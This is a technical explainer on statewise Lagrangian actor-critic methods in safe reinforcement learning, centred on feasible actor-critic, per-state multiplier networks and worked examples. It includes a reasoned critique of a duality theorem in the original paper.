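# Feasible actor-critic and other statewise Lagrangian actor-critic algorithms

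## What can one safety multiplier miss?

In safe reinforcement learning, programs learn a task by trial and error while keeping some measure of harm under a limit. *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) names robotics, navigation and power systems as fields where performance has to be balanced against safety. A common method is to subtract the harm, times a weight, from the reward, and to adjust the weight during training. Usually the whole task has a single weight, called a multiplier in constrained optimisation. The algorithms described here replace it with a neural network that gives every state its own weight. *Feasible Actor-Critic* (Ma, Guan and colleagues, 2021) gave this approach its usual form. The case for using so many weights rests on the shortcomings of a single one.

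### States, rewards and critics

The standard model of a task is a Markov decision process. At each step the learning program, or agent, observes a state $s$ (for a car, perhaps its speed and its distance from an obstacle), takes an action $a$ and receives a reward $r$. The probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives an action for each state, or a probability for each possible action. An episode is one run of the task, and the initial-state distribution $d_0$ gives the probability that an episode starts in each state. To represent safety, the model adds a second signal, the cost $c$. In many experiments the cost is 1 on a step where something dangerous happens and 0 on every other step.

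The algorithms add up rewards and costs over time, multiplying those $t$ steps ahead by $\gamma^t$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below 1. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a cost 100 steps ahead counts about 37 per cent as much as the same cost now, and a steady cost of 0.1 per step adds up to $0.1/(1-0.99) = 10$. Ma and colleagues use this sum to convert a 10 per cent cap on dangerous actions into a limit of 10 on the discounted total cost.

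The cost value of a state is the discounted total that a policy can expect when it starts there:

$$v_C^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t c_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\Big].$$

The reward value $v^\pi(s)$ is defined the same way, with rewards in place of costs. The functions $Q(s,a)$ and $Q_C(s,a)$ are the same reward and cost values with the first action fixed as well as the first state.

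An actor-critic algorithm trains two kinds of network together. The actor is the policy, and the critic estimates $Q$. After each transition, the critic moves its estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next state and action. The actor then shifts towards actions with higher estimates. Safe versions add a cost critic, which learns $Q_C$ from the cost signal in the same way.

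Some of these algorithms, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), are on-policy, so they need fresh experience from the current policy for nearly every update. Off-policy algorithms keep old transitions in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it, so they need much less interaction with the environment. The states in such a batch come from every stage of past episodes and from older versions of the policy, so they are not a sample from $d_0$.

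Feasible actor-critic builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy method. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) describes SAC in its now familiar form. The actor maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, the randomness of its actions, and a temperature sets the size of the bonus. SAC trains two reward critics and uses the smaller of their estimates, because a single critic tends to overestimate. It computes the critics' training targets using slowly updated copies of them, called target networks. TD3 is also off-policy and has paired critics, but its actor is deterministic and it has no entropy bonus.

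### A limit on the average cost

A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost limit $d$ to all this. The problem is to find

$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[v^\pi(s)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[v_C^\pi(s)\big] \le d.$$

The expectation runs over start states, so this is an expectation constraint: it bounds one number, the average cost value.

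Lagrangian methods fold the constraint into the objective. With a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ the Lagrangian is

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = -J(\pi) + \lambda\,\big(C(\pi) - d\big),$$

and training looks for the policy that makes it small and the multiplier that makes it large. The policy step lowers $L$ with $\lambda$ held still. The multiplier step, dual ascent, is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \alpha\,(C(\pi) - d)\big),$$

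where $\alpha$ is a learning rate. The multiplier goes up while the average cost exceeds the limit and comes down while there is slack. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, describe it as a learned penalty coefficient, which is probably the most useful way to think of it.

With neural networks, the policy step becomes an ordinary actor update with one extra term. *SGPC* (2026), a paper on off-policy safe learning, uses the standard actor loss, which averages $-Q(s,\pi(s)) + \lambda\,Q_C(s,\pi(s))$ over replay-buffer states. The method is called SAC-Lag, TD3-Lag or PPO-Lag when added to SAC, TD3 or PPO.

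The multiplier has to change slowly. The convergence proof in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (2018), an early actor-critic of this type, requires the critic to learn fastest, the policy more slowly and the multiplier slowest, so that each can treat the slower ones as fixed. In *SafeRL-Kit*, a toolkit for autonomous driving, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) set the multiplier's learning rate at one thirtieth of the actor's. This slowness can make training oscillate, because the multiplier is in effect a running total of past violations. It is still high when the cost has fallen back to the limit, so the policy becomes too cautious, and then the multiplier falls and the violations return. Stooke and colleagues damp this cycle by making the multiplier also respond to the size of the present violation and its rate of change. Their method makes training steadier but does not change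 the solution it is meant to reach.

### Two start states and one weight

In a small example, episodes last one step and start in state A or state B with equal probability. In each state $s$, the policy picks a cost $a_s$, which is also the cost value of that state. The reward is $-\tfrac12(a_s - p_s)^2$, so it is highest when the cost equals a preferred level $p_s$. Let $p_A = 4$ and $p_B = 20$, and let the cost limit be 10. A can be pictured as an open road and B as a crowded junction, where driving fast is rewarded but dangerous.

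Without a limit the policy picks 4 and 20. The average is 12, which is too high. With a single multiplier the Lagrangian is

$$L = \tfrac12\Big[\tfrac12(a_A-4)^2 + \tfrac12(a_B-20)^2\Big] + \lambda\Big(\tfrac12(a_A + a_B) - 10\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each cost to zero gives $a_A = 4-\lambda$ and $a_B = 20-\lambda$. The average cost is then $12-\lambda$, which equals the limit when $\lambda = 2$.

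| | Start A | Start B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost with no limit | 4 | 20 | 12 |
| Cost at λ = 2 | 2 | 18 | 10 |
| Excess over the limit of 10 | −8 | +8 | 0 |
| Reward at λ = 2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

Dual ascent finds this answer. If the policy re-optimises fully after every multiplier step, the update is $\lambda \leftarrow \lambda + \alpha(2-\lambda)$. Starting from zero with $\alpha = 0.5$, the multiplier goes through 1, 1.5 and 1.75 as it converges to 2. At 2 the average is exactly 10, and the multiplier stops changing because its update depends only on that average. Yet B is still 8 over the limit, and A, which was well inside the limit before the multiplier was applied, has given up 2 units of reward to offset B's excess.

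The optimisation is working correctly. At the solution, allowing one more unit of cost would add the same reward in either state, which is what a designer wants for some kinds of cost. Stooke and colleagues mention wear on a robot's parts, where it matters little which episode caused it. Collisions are different, because an uneventful run on the open road does not undo a collision at the junction.

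SAC itself contains a constraint for which averaging over states is harmless. Its temperature can be tuned by dual ascent to constrain the policy's average entropy. Haarnoja and colleagues deliberately constrain only the average so that the policy can trade entropy between states, acting more randomly where the best action is uncertain and less randomly where it is clear.

The designer could tighten the limit until B's cost falls to 10, which takes $\lambda = 10$. If costs cannot be negative, that pushes A's cost to zero, giving an average cost of 5 and a mean reward of −29. Every start is now within 10, but A loses 8 units of reward even though its cost was already within 10. Separate weights for A and B would avoid that loss.

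Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that a uniform penalty leaves the policy too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in hazardous ones. The example shows both problems, though "uniform penalty" slightly overstates the case, because only the weight on cost is uniform. The actor's penalty term is $\lambda\,Q_C(s,a)$, and the cost critic already varies from state to state. Where every available action has the same expected cost, the term doesn't affect the choice of action, however large $\lambda$ is. A single multiplier does harm in states like A, where the policy could reduce the cost but doesn't need to.

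Averages can also hide unsafe cases outside control problems. When a language model is fine-tuned with a limit on expected harm, the negative costs of safe prompt-response pairs can cancel the positive costs of unsafe ones. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) calls this "safety compensation".

### Starts that no policy can make safe

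It would be natural to demand that every state meet the limit. In most physical tasks that is impossible, and Ma and colleagues use emergency braking to show why. A car approaches a fixed obstacle. The state is the car's speed $v$ and its distance from the obstacle, the action is how hard to brake, and the reward favours braking as little as possible. The brakes can deliver at most 5 m/s². A car that brakes fully from speed $v$ travels $v^2/(2\cdot 5)$ metres before it stops, so it can avoid a collision only if

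$$v^2 \le 2\cdot 5\cdot \text{distance}.$$

(The paper's appendix gives the inequality in this direction, but a figure caption reverses it.) At 10 m/s the car needs 10 metres to stop, so it can stop with 12 metres to go. With 8 metres to go, it has not hit anything yet, but even under the best policy it will crash at about 4.5 m/s.

A state is feasible if at least one policy meets the cost limit from it, that is, if $v_C^\pi(s) \le d$ for some $\pi$. The feasible region is the set of all such states, and every other state is infeasible. The task determines this region, so training cannot enlarge it, but stronger brakes can. *The Feasibility Theory of Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) gives a tutorial version of the same task with maximum braking of 10 m/s², where 5 metres is enough to stop from the same speed.

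Each policy also has its own feasible region, the set of states from which it meets the limit, and this region can be much smaller. In the two-state example, both A and B are feasible because a policy can choose a cost of 10 in B, but the single multiplier produces a policy that is safe only from A.

The meaning of "feasible" depends on the cost limit. In the braking task, where a collision has a cost of 1 and the limit is zero, a start is feasible if the car can avoid ever crashing from there. With a limit of 10, a feasible start may still involve a fair number of dangerous steps.

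Ma and colleagues trained a braking policy with a single multiplier and a plain policy-gradient method, drawing start states evenly from the feasible region. They then ran the policy from a 100-by-100 grid of speeds and distances and recorded where it crashed. The safe starts matched the true feasible region poorly. However, this result comes from one trained policy, and the average constraint may not be the only cause, because undertraining alone could also produce a poor match. Yang and colleagues found that a braking policy's feasible region was small after 10 training iterations and close to that of an optimal controller after 10,000.

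*Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) compared several methods on emergency braking from 15 start states. After 1,600 updates, PPO-Lag still failed to stop in time from at least one of them. Constrained policy optimisation, which also limits the average cost but enforces the limit within each policy update, stopped in time from all 15, though its control cost averaged 39 per cent above the optimum. A policy trained under an average constraint can therefore be safe from every tested start, but the constraint does not guarantee safety from any particular one.

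Infeasible starting states make the problem worse for a single multiplier because their costs count toward the same average as those of all other states. If no policy could bring B below 19 in the two-state example, A would have to fall to 1 to keep the average at 10, and the multiplier would settle at 3. With a limit of zero, the multiplier would never settle. If one episode in a thousand begins 8 metres from the obstacle at 10 m/s, the average collision cost stays above zero under every policy, and exact dual ascent keeps raising $\lambda$ for as long as training lasts. The reward then counts for less and less in all states, including those from which the car could easily have stopped. Ma and colleagues avoided this in their braking test by starting every training episode inside the feasible region, which they could do because the braking task has a formula for that region.

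## What changes when every state has its own multiplier?

In constrained optimisation each multiplier belongs to one constraint, so giving A and B separate weights means giving them separate limits. Ma and colleagues therefore drop the limit on the average cost value and put a limit on the cost value of each start. Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the set of states in which an episode can begin, and $\mathcal{I}_F$ the feasible states among them. The statewise problem is

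$$\max_\pi \; J(\pi) \quad\text{subject to}\quad v_C^\pi(s) \le d \;\text{ for every } s \in \mathcal{I}_F.$$

The objective is still the average reward over $d_0$. Infeasible starts carry no constraint, since no policy could meet it.

A statewise limit removes the average over starting states, but each state's cost value is still an average over random actions and transitions. A policy whose cost from B is 0 in half of its runs and 20 in the other half still meets a limit of 10 in B. Ma and colleagues contrast their aim with earlier work that limits a percentile of the cost instead of its mean. A percentile limit guards against high-cost runs, but it still pools all starting states, so the policy can remain unsafe from a particular one. If every episode begins in the same state, the statewise and expectation problems are identical.

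The constraint also applies only to states where an episode can start. Other states have no limit of their own, but costs incurred in them count towards the cost value of the start state that led there.

### From a sum over states to a sample

With one constraint per feasible start, the Lagrangian has one penalty term per feasible start:

$$L_{\text{sum}}(\pi,\lambda) = -\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\big[v^\pi(s)\big] + \sum_{s\in\mathcal{I}_F}\lambda(s)\,\big(v_C^\pi(s)-d\big).$$

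No learning algorithm can compute this sum in a realistic task. Speeds and distances are continuous, so it has infinitely many terms. It also runs over the feasible starts, which are rarely known in advance. What an agent can do is begin episodes, which amounts to drawing states from $d_0$. Ma and colleagues therefore move the penalty inside the expectation:

$$L(\pi,\lambda) = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_0}\Big[-v^\pi(s) + \lambda(s)\,\big(v_C^\pi(s)-d\big)\Big].$$

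This is the statewise Lagrangian. An algorithm can estimate it from a batch of states, and a neural network can supply $\lambda(s)$ for any state in the batch. (The practical algorithm draws its batches from the replay buffer instead of $d_0$, which is a further change.)

In their Theorem 7, Ma and colleagues show that the sampled version solves the same problem. The argument starts by multiplying each constraint by the probability of its state:

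$$d_0(s)\,\big(v_C^\pi(s)-d\big) \le 0.$$

Where $d_0(s)$ is positive, dividing by it gives back the original constraint, so exactly the same policies are allowed. The Lagrangian of the rescaled problem contains the sum of $\lambda(s)\,d_0(s)\,(v_C^\pi(s)-d)$ over the starts, and a sum weighted by $d_0$ is an expectation over $d_0$. The solution is therefore the same, but the multipliers come out on a different scale. If $\mu(s)$ is the multiplier that a state has in the original sum, then

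$$\mu(s) = d_0(s)\,\lambda(s).$$

For continuous states, $d_0$ is a density and the sum becomes an integral, but the argument does not change.

The theorem assumes that an optimal policy and an optimal multiplier function exist. They do not exist if an infeasible state, one whose excess cost is positive under every policy, has positive probability of starting an episode, because raising that state's multiplier raises the Lagrangian without limit. The proof excludes this case by treating $d_0$ as zero outside the feasible starting states. A state that never starts an episode has $d_0(s) = 0$ and contributes nothing to the expectation, so the theorem puts no condition on its multiplier.

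### Two start states and two weights

In the example with starts A and B, the preferred costs are 4 and 20 and the limit is 10. With a separate multiplier for each start, the policy that minimises the Lagrangian picks $a_A = 4 - \lambda(A)$ and $a_B = 20 - \lambda(B)$. Dual ascent now updates each multiplier with its own state's excess, which is the cost minus the limit. The cost in A starts 6 below the limit, so $\lambda(A)$ stays at zero. The excess in B is $10 - \lambda(B)$. With a learning rate of 0.5, $\lambda(B)$ rises to 5, 7.5 and 8.75 and converges to 10, where the cost in B equals the limit.

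| | One multiplier, average limit 10 | One multiplier, tightened until B is safe | One multiplier per state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier in A and B | 2 and 2 | 10 and 10 | 0 and 10 |
| Cost in A | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Cost in B | 18 | 10 | 10 |
| Average cost | 10 | 5 | 7 |
| Mean reward | −2 | −29 | −25 |

The policies in both right-hand columns keep every start within the limit, and the one with separate weights earns 4 more on average because it leaves behavior from A unchanged. This is the real advantage of a statewise multiplier, though it is modest in this example. Making B safe lowers the reward from B by 50 units however the weights are set.

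A single multiplier can fail to constrain a dangerous start state that is rare. Suppose B begins only one episode in a hundred. The unconstrained average cost is then $0.99\times4 + 0.01\times20 = 4.16$, well under the limit, so a single multiplier stays at zero and the cost in B remains 20. The statewise solution still has a cost of 10 in B and 4 in the other start state, and its average reward is only half a unit lower.

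The rescaling in Theorem 7 divides each state's multiplier by the probability that an episode starts there. In the original sum, the multiplier of B is 5 when B begins half of the episodes and 0.1 when it begins one in a hundred. In the sampled Lagrangian, it is 10 in both cases. A multiplier network therefore doesn't have to learn how often each start occurs, but it gets fewer samples from which to learn the multiplier for a rare start.

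### How to read a multiplier

At the optimum, provided that strong duality holds (more on this below), every feasible start satisfies

$$\lambda^*(s)\,\big(v_C^{\pi^*}(s)-d\big) = 0.$$

Complementary slackness requires a state's multiplier to be zero if its cost value is below the limit, and its cost value to equal the limit if the multiplier is positive. Ma and colleagues use this condition to classify states. They take a zero multiplier to mean that a state is inside the feasible region, a positive finite one to mean that it is on the region's boundary, and an infinite one to mean that it is infeasible. An infeasible state's multiplier keeps growing because its cost value never falls below the limit. *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) formally allows the multiplier function to take an infinite value, but caps it at a large number in practice.

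A version of the example with many starts shows how these readings fit together. Let the starts be spread evenly between 4 and 20, with each start $s$ preferring a cost equal to $s$, and keep the limit at 10. The statewise solution is

$$a_s = \min(s, 10), \qquad \lambda^*(s) = \max(0,\, s-10).$$

The multiplier is zero up to $s = 10$ and then rises linearly to 10 at $s = 20$. At $s = 10$, both the multiplier and the slack are zero. Ma and colleagues leave this case out of their statement, which pairs a zero multiplier only with a cost value strictly below the limit. The general condition in Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* allows both to be zero. The omission does little harm, but a zero multiplier does not prove that a state's cost value is strictly below the limit.

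B has a positive multiplier and lies on the boundary of the optimal policy's own feasible region, because pursuing reward raises the cost to the limit and the constraint stops it there. B is still far from infeasible, since the policy could choose a cost of zero. A positive multiplier therefore means that safety and reward conflict in that state, but it doesn't measure how close the state is to being infeasible.

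Boyd and Vandenberghe show that, when the optimal value is differentiable, a finite multiplier equals the rate at which the optimum improves as its constraint loosens. Raising the limit for B alone from 10 to 11 would lift the reward there from −50 to −40.5, a gain of 9.5, which is close to the multiplier of 10. The match becomes exact for very small changes. So $\lambda(s)$ measures the marginal reward given up per unit of cost avoided. Two states can be equally dangerous and have very different multipliers if behaving safely sacrifices little reward in one and a lot in the other. In the example with many starts, a start that prefers a cost of 10.1 has a multiplier of only 0.1, although its cost value at the solution is 10, the same as B's.

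### Can a stricter limit earn more reward?

Ma and colleagues claim, in both the abstract and the theory, that the best reward under statewise constraints is at least as high as under an expectation constraint. The table suggests otherwise, with a reward of −25 under statewise constraints and −2 under the expectation constraint, and another of their theorems disproves the claim.

That theorem, Theorem 8, concerns tasks in which every possible start is feasible. A policy that keeps each start's cost value at or below $d$ also keeps the average at or below $d$, because an average cannot exceed the largest number in it. The policies that are safe in the statewise sense are therefore a subset of those that are safe on average. The best policy in a subset cannot beat the best policy in the whole set, so

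$$J^*_{\text{stw}} \le J^*_{\text{exp}},$$

where the subscripts stand for the statewise and expectation problems.

The paper's Theorem 9 gives the reverse inequality, $J^*_{\text{stw}} \ge J^*_{\text{exp}}$. It assumes that the feasible starts and the policies form convex sets, that the reward value is concave and the cost value convex over both, and that each start satisfies Slater's condition, meaning some policy has a cost value strictly below the limit there. Slater's condition makes every start feasible, so Theorem 8 applies as well. Both inequalities can hold only if the two rewards are equal. That happens when some policy that is optimal under the average limit already respects the limit at every start, in which case the statewise constraint was not needed.

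The authors explain Theorem 9 by flexibility: a single multiplier gives the dual problem one variable to adjust, while a multiplier function gives it one per state. The flexibility is real, but it works against the policy, because training picks the multipliers that make the Lagrangian large. A constant is a special case of a function of state, and for constant $\lambda$ the two Lagrangians are the same. Maximising over all non-negative functions must therefore give at least as large a result as maximising over constants:

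$$\max_{\lambda(\cdot)\ge 0}\;\inf_\pi L(\pi,\lambda) \;\ge\; \max_{\lambda\ge 0}\;\inf_\pi L(\pi,\lambda).$$

Theorem 9 gives this inequality between the dual optima in the opposite direction. When strong duality holds, each dual optimum equals the negative of the corresponding best reward, so the corrected inequality again gives $J^*_{\text{stw}} \le J^*_{\text{exp}}$. This argument does not use convexity.

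The two-state example makes the comparison concrete. After the policy has chosen its best costs, the Lagrangian is

$$\tfrac12\Big[-6\lambda(A) - \tfrac12\lambda(A)^2\Big] + \tfrac12\Big[10\lambda(B) - \tfrac12\lambda(B)^2\Big].$$

If the two multipliers must be equal, this is $2\lambda - \tfrac12\lambda^2$, which peaks at 2 when $\lambda = 2$. If they can differ, it peaks at 25, with $\lambda(A) = 0$ and $\lambda(B) = 10$. Those peaks are the negatives of the two rewards in the table.

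The error in the proof is in Lemma 10. If $f(x,y)$ is convex in $x$ and $y$ together, minimising over $y$ leaves a convex function of $x$, as Boyd and Vandenberghe state in their treatment of partial minimisation, not a concave one as in the lemma. For instance, minimising $x^2+y^2$ over $y$ leaves $x^2$. The slip may come from the similar but true statement that the minimised Lagrangian is concave in the multiplier $\lambda$, whereas the proof needs concavity in the state. Concavity in $\lambda$ holds because the Lagrangian is a straight-line function of $\lambda$ for each fixed policy, and the minimum of many straight lines is concave.

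Let $M(s)$ be the dual optimum for an agent that always starts in $s$. The proof relies on $M$ being concave because it compares the two problems through the average start. It first shows that the expectation problem's dual optimum is at least $M$ at the average start. It then uses the supposed concavity to conclude that $M$ at the average start is at least the average of $M$ over all starts. But under the paper's convexity assumptions, $M$ is a maximum of convex functions and therefore convex, so $M$ at the average start is at most that average.

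The example with starts between 4 and 20 is a counterexample to this step. Its reward, $-\tfrac12(a-s)^2$, is jointly concave in the state and action, and its cost is linear, so it has the kind of convexity the proof relies on. A single multiplier settles at 2, which lowers the cost by 2 at every start and gives a mean reward of −2. The function $M(s)$ is zero up to 10 and $\tfrac12(s-10)^2$ beyond. It equals 2 at the average start, 12, but its average over all starts is about 10.4. The proof requires the first value to be at least as large as the second, which is false here. The best mean reward under the statewise constraint is about −10.4, well below the −2 achieved with a single multiplier.

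A statewise formulation can legitimately yield more reward than an expectation constraint in one situation, which neither theorem covers. Suppose again that no policy can bring the cost in B below 19, so the average limit forces A down to 1 and the mean reward is −2.5. The statewise problem places no limit on B, because B is infeasible, and leaves A at 4, the cost that maximizes its reward. Even if a growing multiplier forces B down to 19, the mean reward is −0.25. This extra reward comes with an average cost of 11.5, which the expectation constraint forbids. Whether that is an improvement depends on the kind of cost, though for collisions it probably is.

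Theorem 9 cannot explain why Ma and colleagues measured higher rewards than their single-multiplier baselines on some tasks. The baselines may not have reached their own optimum, the underlying learning algorithms may differ in quality, or the tasks may include infeasible starting states.

### What strong duality assumes

Training a policy and multipliers against each other solves the dual problem, which is to find the best policy for any given multipliers and then choose the multipliers that make the resulting value largest. When the objective is written as a quantity to minimise, the dual optimum is never larger than the optimum of the constrained problem. Strong duality means that the two are equal. Without it, the multipliers may converge to values that don't correspond to any solution of the constrained problem, and interpretations of them based on complementary slackness are no longer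 justified.

Even a single state with two actions can produce a duality gap when policies are deterministic. Suppose one action has cost 0 and reward 0, the other has cost 20 and reward 20, and the limit is 10. A deterministic policy has to take the safe action and earn 0. In the dual problem, the Lagrangian is $-10\lambda$ for the safe action and $-20+10\lambda$ for the risky one. The best multiplier is 1, where both equal −10, so the dual optimum corresponds to a reward of 10, which no deterministic policy can earn within the limit. Because the two actions tie at that multiplier, a policy that minimises the Lagrangian may pick the one that breaks the limit. Choosing each action with probability 1/2 closes the gap, because the expected cost and expected reward are then both 10.

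The same trick works for whole policies. An agent can toss a coin at the start of an episode to choose which of two policies to follow until the end, and its expected reward and cost are then weighted averages of the two policies' values. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (2019) proves strong duality for expectation constraints under Slater's condition by showing that the best achievable reward is a concave function of the constraint limits. The standard theorem for convex problems does not apply directly because, as *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, these problems are not concave in the policy.

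With statewise constraints, mixing still works for every starting state at once if the agent can remember the result of its coin toss. With a single constraint on the average, it doesn't need to remember. Some memoryless policy, one that looks only at the current state, visits each state and action as often on average as the mixture does, so it earns the same reward at the same cost. But when every starting state has its own limit, a single memoryless policy would have to reproduce the right behaviour for each one separately, which may be impossible.

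Consider two equally likely starts, X and Y, that both lead to a junction. The agent arrives with an accumulated cost of 0 from X and 6 from Y. At the junction it chooses a further cost $a$ and receives reward $-\tfrac12(a-20)^2$. Total cost from each start must not exceed 10, and there is no discounting. An agent that remembers its start can choose $a=10$ after X and $a=4$ after Y, for a mean reward of −89. A memoryless agent must choose the same $a$ after both, so it can do no better than $a=4$, for a mean reward of −128.

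This coupling between starts causes a second problem in the proof of Theorem 9. To compute the statewise dual optimum, the proof minimises the Lagrangian separately for each start and then averages the results, on the grounds that a sufficiently flexible policy can fit every state. In the junction example, this gives 89, but the correct figure for memoryless policies is 128. The method would work with a constant multiplier, because one memoryless policy is then optimal from every start (as long as rewards and costs have the same discount factor). It fails when the multiplier varies between starts, which is the case the theorem covers.

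Cordiano, He and De Schutter (2026), in *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints*, avoid the problem by treating each start separately. Their constraint limits the probability that a system ever leaves a safe set. They prove strong duality for each feasible start under a form of Slater's condition, again by mixing policies, and obtain an optimal multiplier that is a function of the start, $\lambda^*(s_0)$. Their controller keeps that multiplier for the whole episode, so at the junction it would apply a weight of 10 after X and 16 after Y. Feasible actor-critic uses the multiplier of the agent's current state, so its weight at the junction is the same after either start. The proof is good evidence that a limit on each start calls for a multiplier that depends on the start, but it doesn't carry over to a policy that uses a new multiplier at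 every step.

Ma and colleagues say in a footnote that they assume strong duality "for simplicity", and they argue that the multipliers remained informative in complex tasks where the assumption may fail. Zhang and colleagues, who train a multiplier network by a different rule, state the assumption in full. Their convergence proof requires the reward to be concave in the policy and the constraint to be convex in it, for every state. They explain that convexity usually comes from rewriting the problem in terms of how often the policy visits each state and action, which is hard to extend to infinitely many constraints. Their theory also uses deterministic policies, which rules out choosing actions at random. Neural-network policies for walking robots or driving almost certainly do not satisfy these conditions exactly, so the theory describes an idealised version of the algorithms.

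A separate difficulty is that Slater's condition fails in every state when the limit is zero, as it is for collisions. Costs are usually non-negative, so no policy can get strictly below the limit. The excess cost is then never negative, so with exact cost values dual ascent can never lower a multiplier. The multiplier can keep growing even in a feasible state, as it would in an infeasible one. Let the cost be $a^2$, the limit 0 and the reward $-\tfrac12(a-4)^2$. Choosing $a = 0$ meets the limit, but for any finite multiplier $\lambda$ the action that maximizes the Lagrangian is $a = 4/(1+2\lambda)$, which is above zero. The excess cost therefore shrinks but never reaches zero, and the multiplier keeps growing.

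## How was a multiplier first learned as a function of state?

In 2019, two years before feasible actor-critic, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues used a neural network to produce a separate multiplier for each state in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*. Their algorithm was meant to make robots move more smoothly by preventing bang-bang control, in which a policy keeps switching its motors between full force in opposite directions. Such a policy can earn a very high reward in simulation, but on a real robot it wastes energy and wears out the joints.

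The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty for control effort from the reward. This requires finding the right weight for the penalty, and a weight that works for one task may fail on another. Bohez and colleagues at DeepMind instead let the designer specify how well the robot must do its task. The algorithm then searches for the policy that meets this standard with the least effort.

### A floor on reward in every visited state

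This reverses the usual roles of reward and cost. The policy minimises cost, and the constraint is a floor on the reward value:

$$\min_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_{s,a\sim\pi}\big[Q_r(s,a)\big] \ge \bar V_r, \qquad \bar V_r = \frac{\bar r}{1-\gamma}.$$

Here $Q_r$ and $Q_c$ are the reward and cost values for a given first action, and $\bar r$ is the designer's target reward per step. If the reward is speed, a target of 0.5 m/s with $\gamma = 0.99$ gives a floor of 50. The averages are over all states the policy visits, not just the start states.

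The multiplier now weights the reward, so a large one makes the policy concentrate on the task. Bohez and colleagues point out that the same theory works for a limit on cost, so the reversal matters little in theory, but it does affect the start of training. An untrained policy can't do the task and falls below the reward floor, which rules out methods that must start with a policy that satisfies the constraint. The multiplier therefore starts at its highest allowed value, so that the policy learns the task first and reduces cost later.

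A robot could meet this floor on average by alternating between running and standing still. To prevent that, Bohez and colleagues put the floor on every state that the policy visits, and gave each state its own multiplier:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi}\Big[\min_{\lambda(s)\ge 0}\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi}\big[\lambda(s)\,\big(Q_r(s,a)-\bar V_r\big) - Q_c(s,a)\big]\Big].$$

The constraint is statewise because the minimisation is inside the expectation over states. If a state's reward value is at or above the floor, the minimum is at $\lambda(s)=0$ and only the cost remains. If it is below the floor, raising $\lambda(s)$ lowers the result without limit. A policy therefore can't score well unless it meets the floor in every state it visits.

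Bohez and colleagues say these constraints apply to instantaneous values, which is a little too strong because $Q_r$ is a discounted sum. At $\gamma = 0.99$, it depends mostly on the next 100 steps or so, which is one second for their walking robot. The robot could stand still for one step and still meet the lower bound by moving 1 per cent faster afterwards, so the constraint mainly rules out longer slow stretches.

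### One critic with three outputs

Bohez and colleagues assumed that nearby states need similar multipliers, just as they usually have similar values, so a network can generalise to states it has not seen. They trained a single critic that outputs $\lambda(s)$, $Q_r(s,a)$ and $Q_c(s,a)$, with some weights shared between the three outputs.

The multiplier's part of the critic loss is the average of $\lambda(s)\,(Q_r(s,a)-\bar V_r)$ over each replay-buffer batch, with $Q_r$ held fixed. Reducing this loss is dual ascent with the signs reversed. Feasible actor-critic uses essentially the same rule to train its multiplier network, which is separate from the critics. A scale factor, which ranged from 1 on the simplest tasks to 0.0001 on a real robot arm, balances the multiplier loss against the value losses.

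The policy update came from maximum a posteriori policy optimisation (MPO), an off-policy actor-critic method. For each state in a batch, MPO samples several actions, gives more weight to those with higher estimated values, and fits the new policy to the weighted actions while keeping it close to the old one. Bohez and colleagues say any other value-based off-policy method could be used instead.

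Their assumption about nearby states is plausible for steady walking, but weaker at the edge of a feasible region. In the emergency-braking task, the ideal multiplier is finite for a car that can only just stop in time and infinite for one a few centimetres closer to the obstacle. A smooth network has to blur that jump. Zhang and colleagues write in their 2026 paper on multiplier networks that this can cause the network to wrongly penalise safe states because they lie close to hazards.

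### Keeping the combined value bounded

If the policy takes a long time to reach the floor, the multiplier can grow very large, and the values used in the policy update then swing widely. Bohez and colleagues dealt with this by writing the multiplier as $\lambda = e^{\lambda'}$ and dividing the combined value by $e^{\lambda'}+1$:

$$Q_{\lambda'}(s,a) = \frac{e^{\lambda'}\big(Q_r(s,a)-\bar V_r\big) - Q_c(s,a)}{e^{\lambda'}+1}.$$

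The exponential keeps the multiplier positive. The division makes the two weights add up to 1, so the result can't exceed the larger of the two terms in magnitude. Suppose the reward value is 20 below the floor and the cost value is 30. With a multiplier of 99, the combined value is −2,010 without the division and −20.1 with it. A cap on $\lambda'$ also keeps a small weight on the cost. Stooke and colleagues later divided by $1+\lambda$ for the same reason, with a single multiplier.

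The multiplier's update must leave out the denominator. Differentiating the whole fraction with respect to $\lambda'$ gives a gradient proportional to $Q_r-\bar V_r+Q_c$, so the multiplier would settle with the reward value below the floor by the cost value. Bohez and colleagues avoid this by differentiating only the first term of the numerator, which gives a gradient that changes sign exactly at the floor.

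When the whole task has one multiplier, the division rescales the entire objective and leaves the best policy unchanged. If each state has its own multiplier, the division rescales each state by a different amount. This doesn't change the best action in a state considered alone, but a single policy network is trained on all the states, and the division stops those with huge multipliers from dominating the training. The actor loss in feasible actor-critic doesn't include this division.

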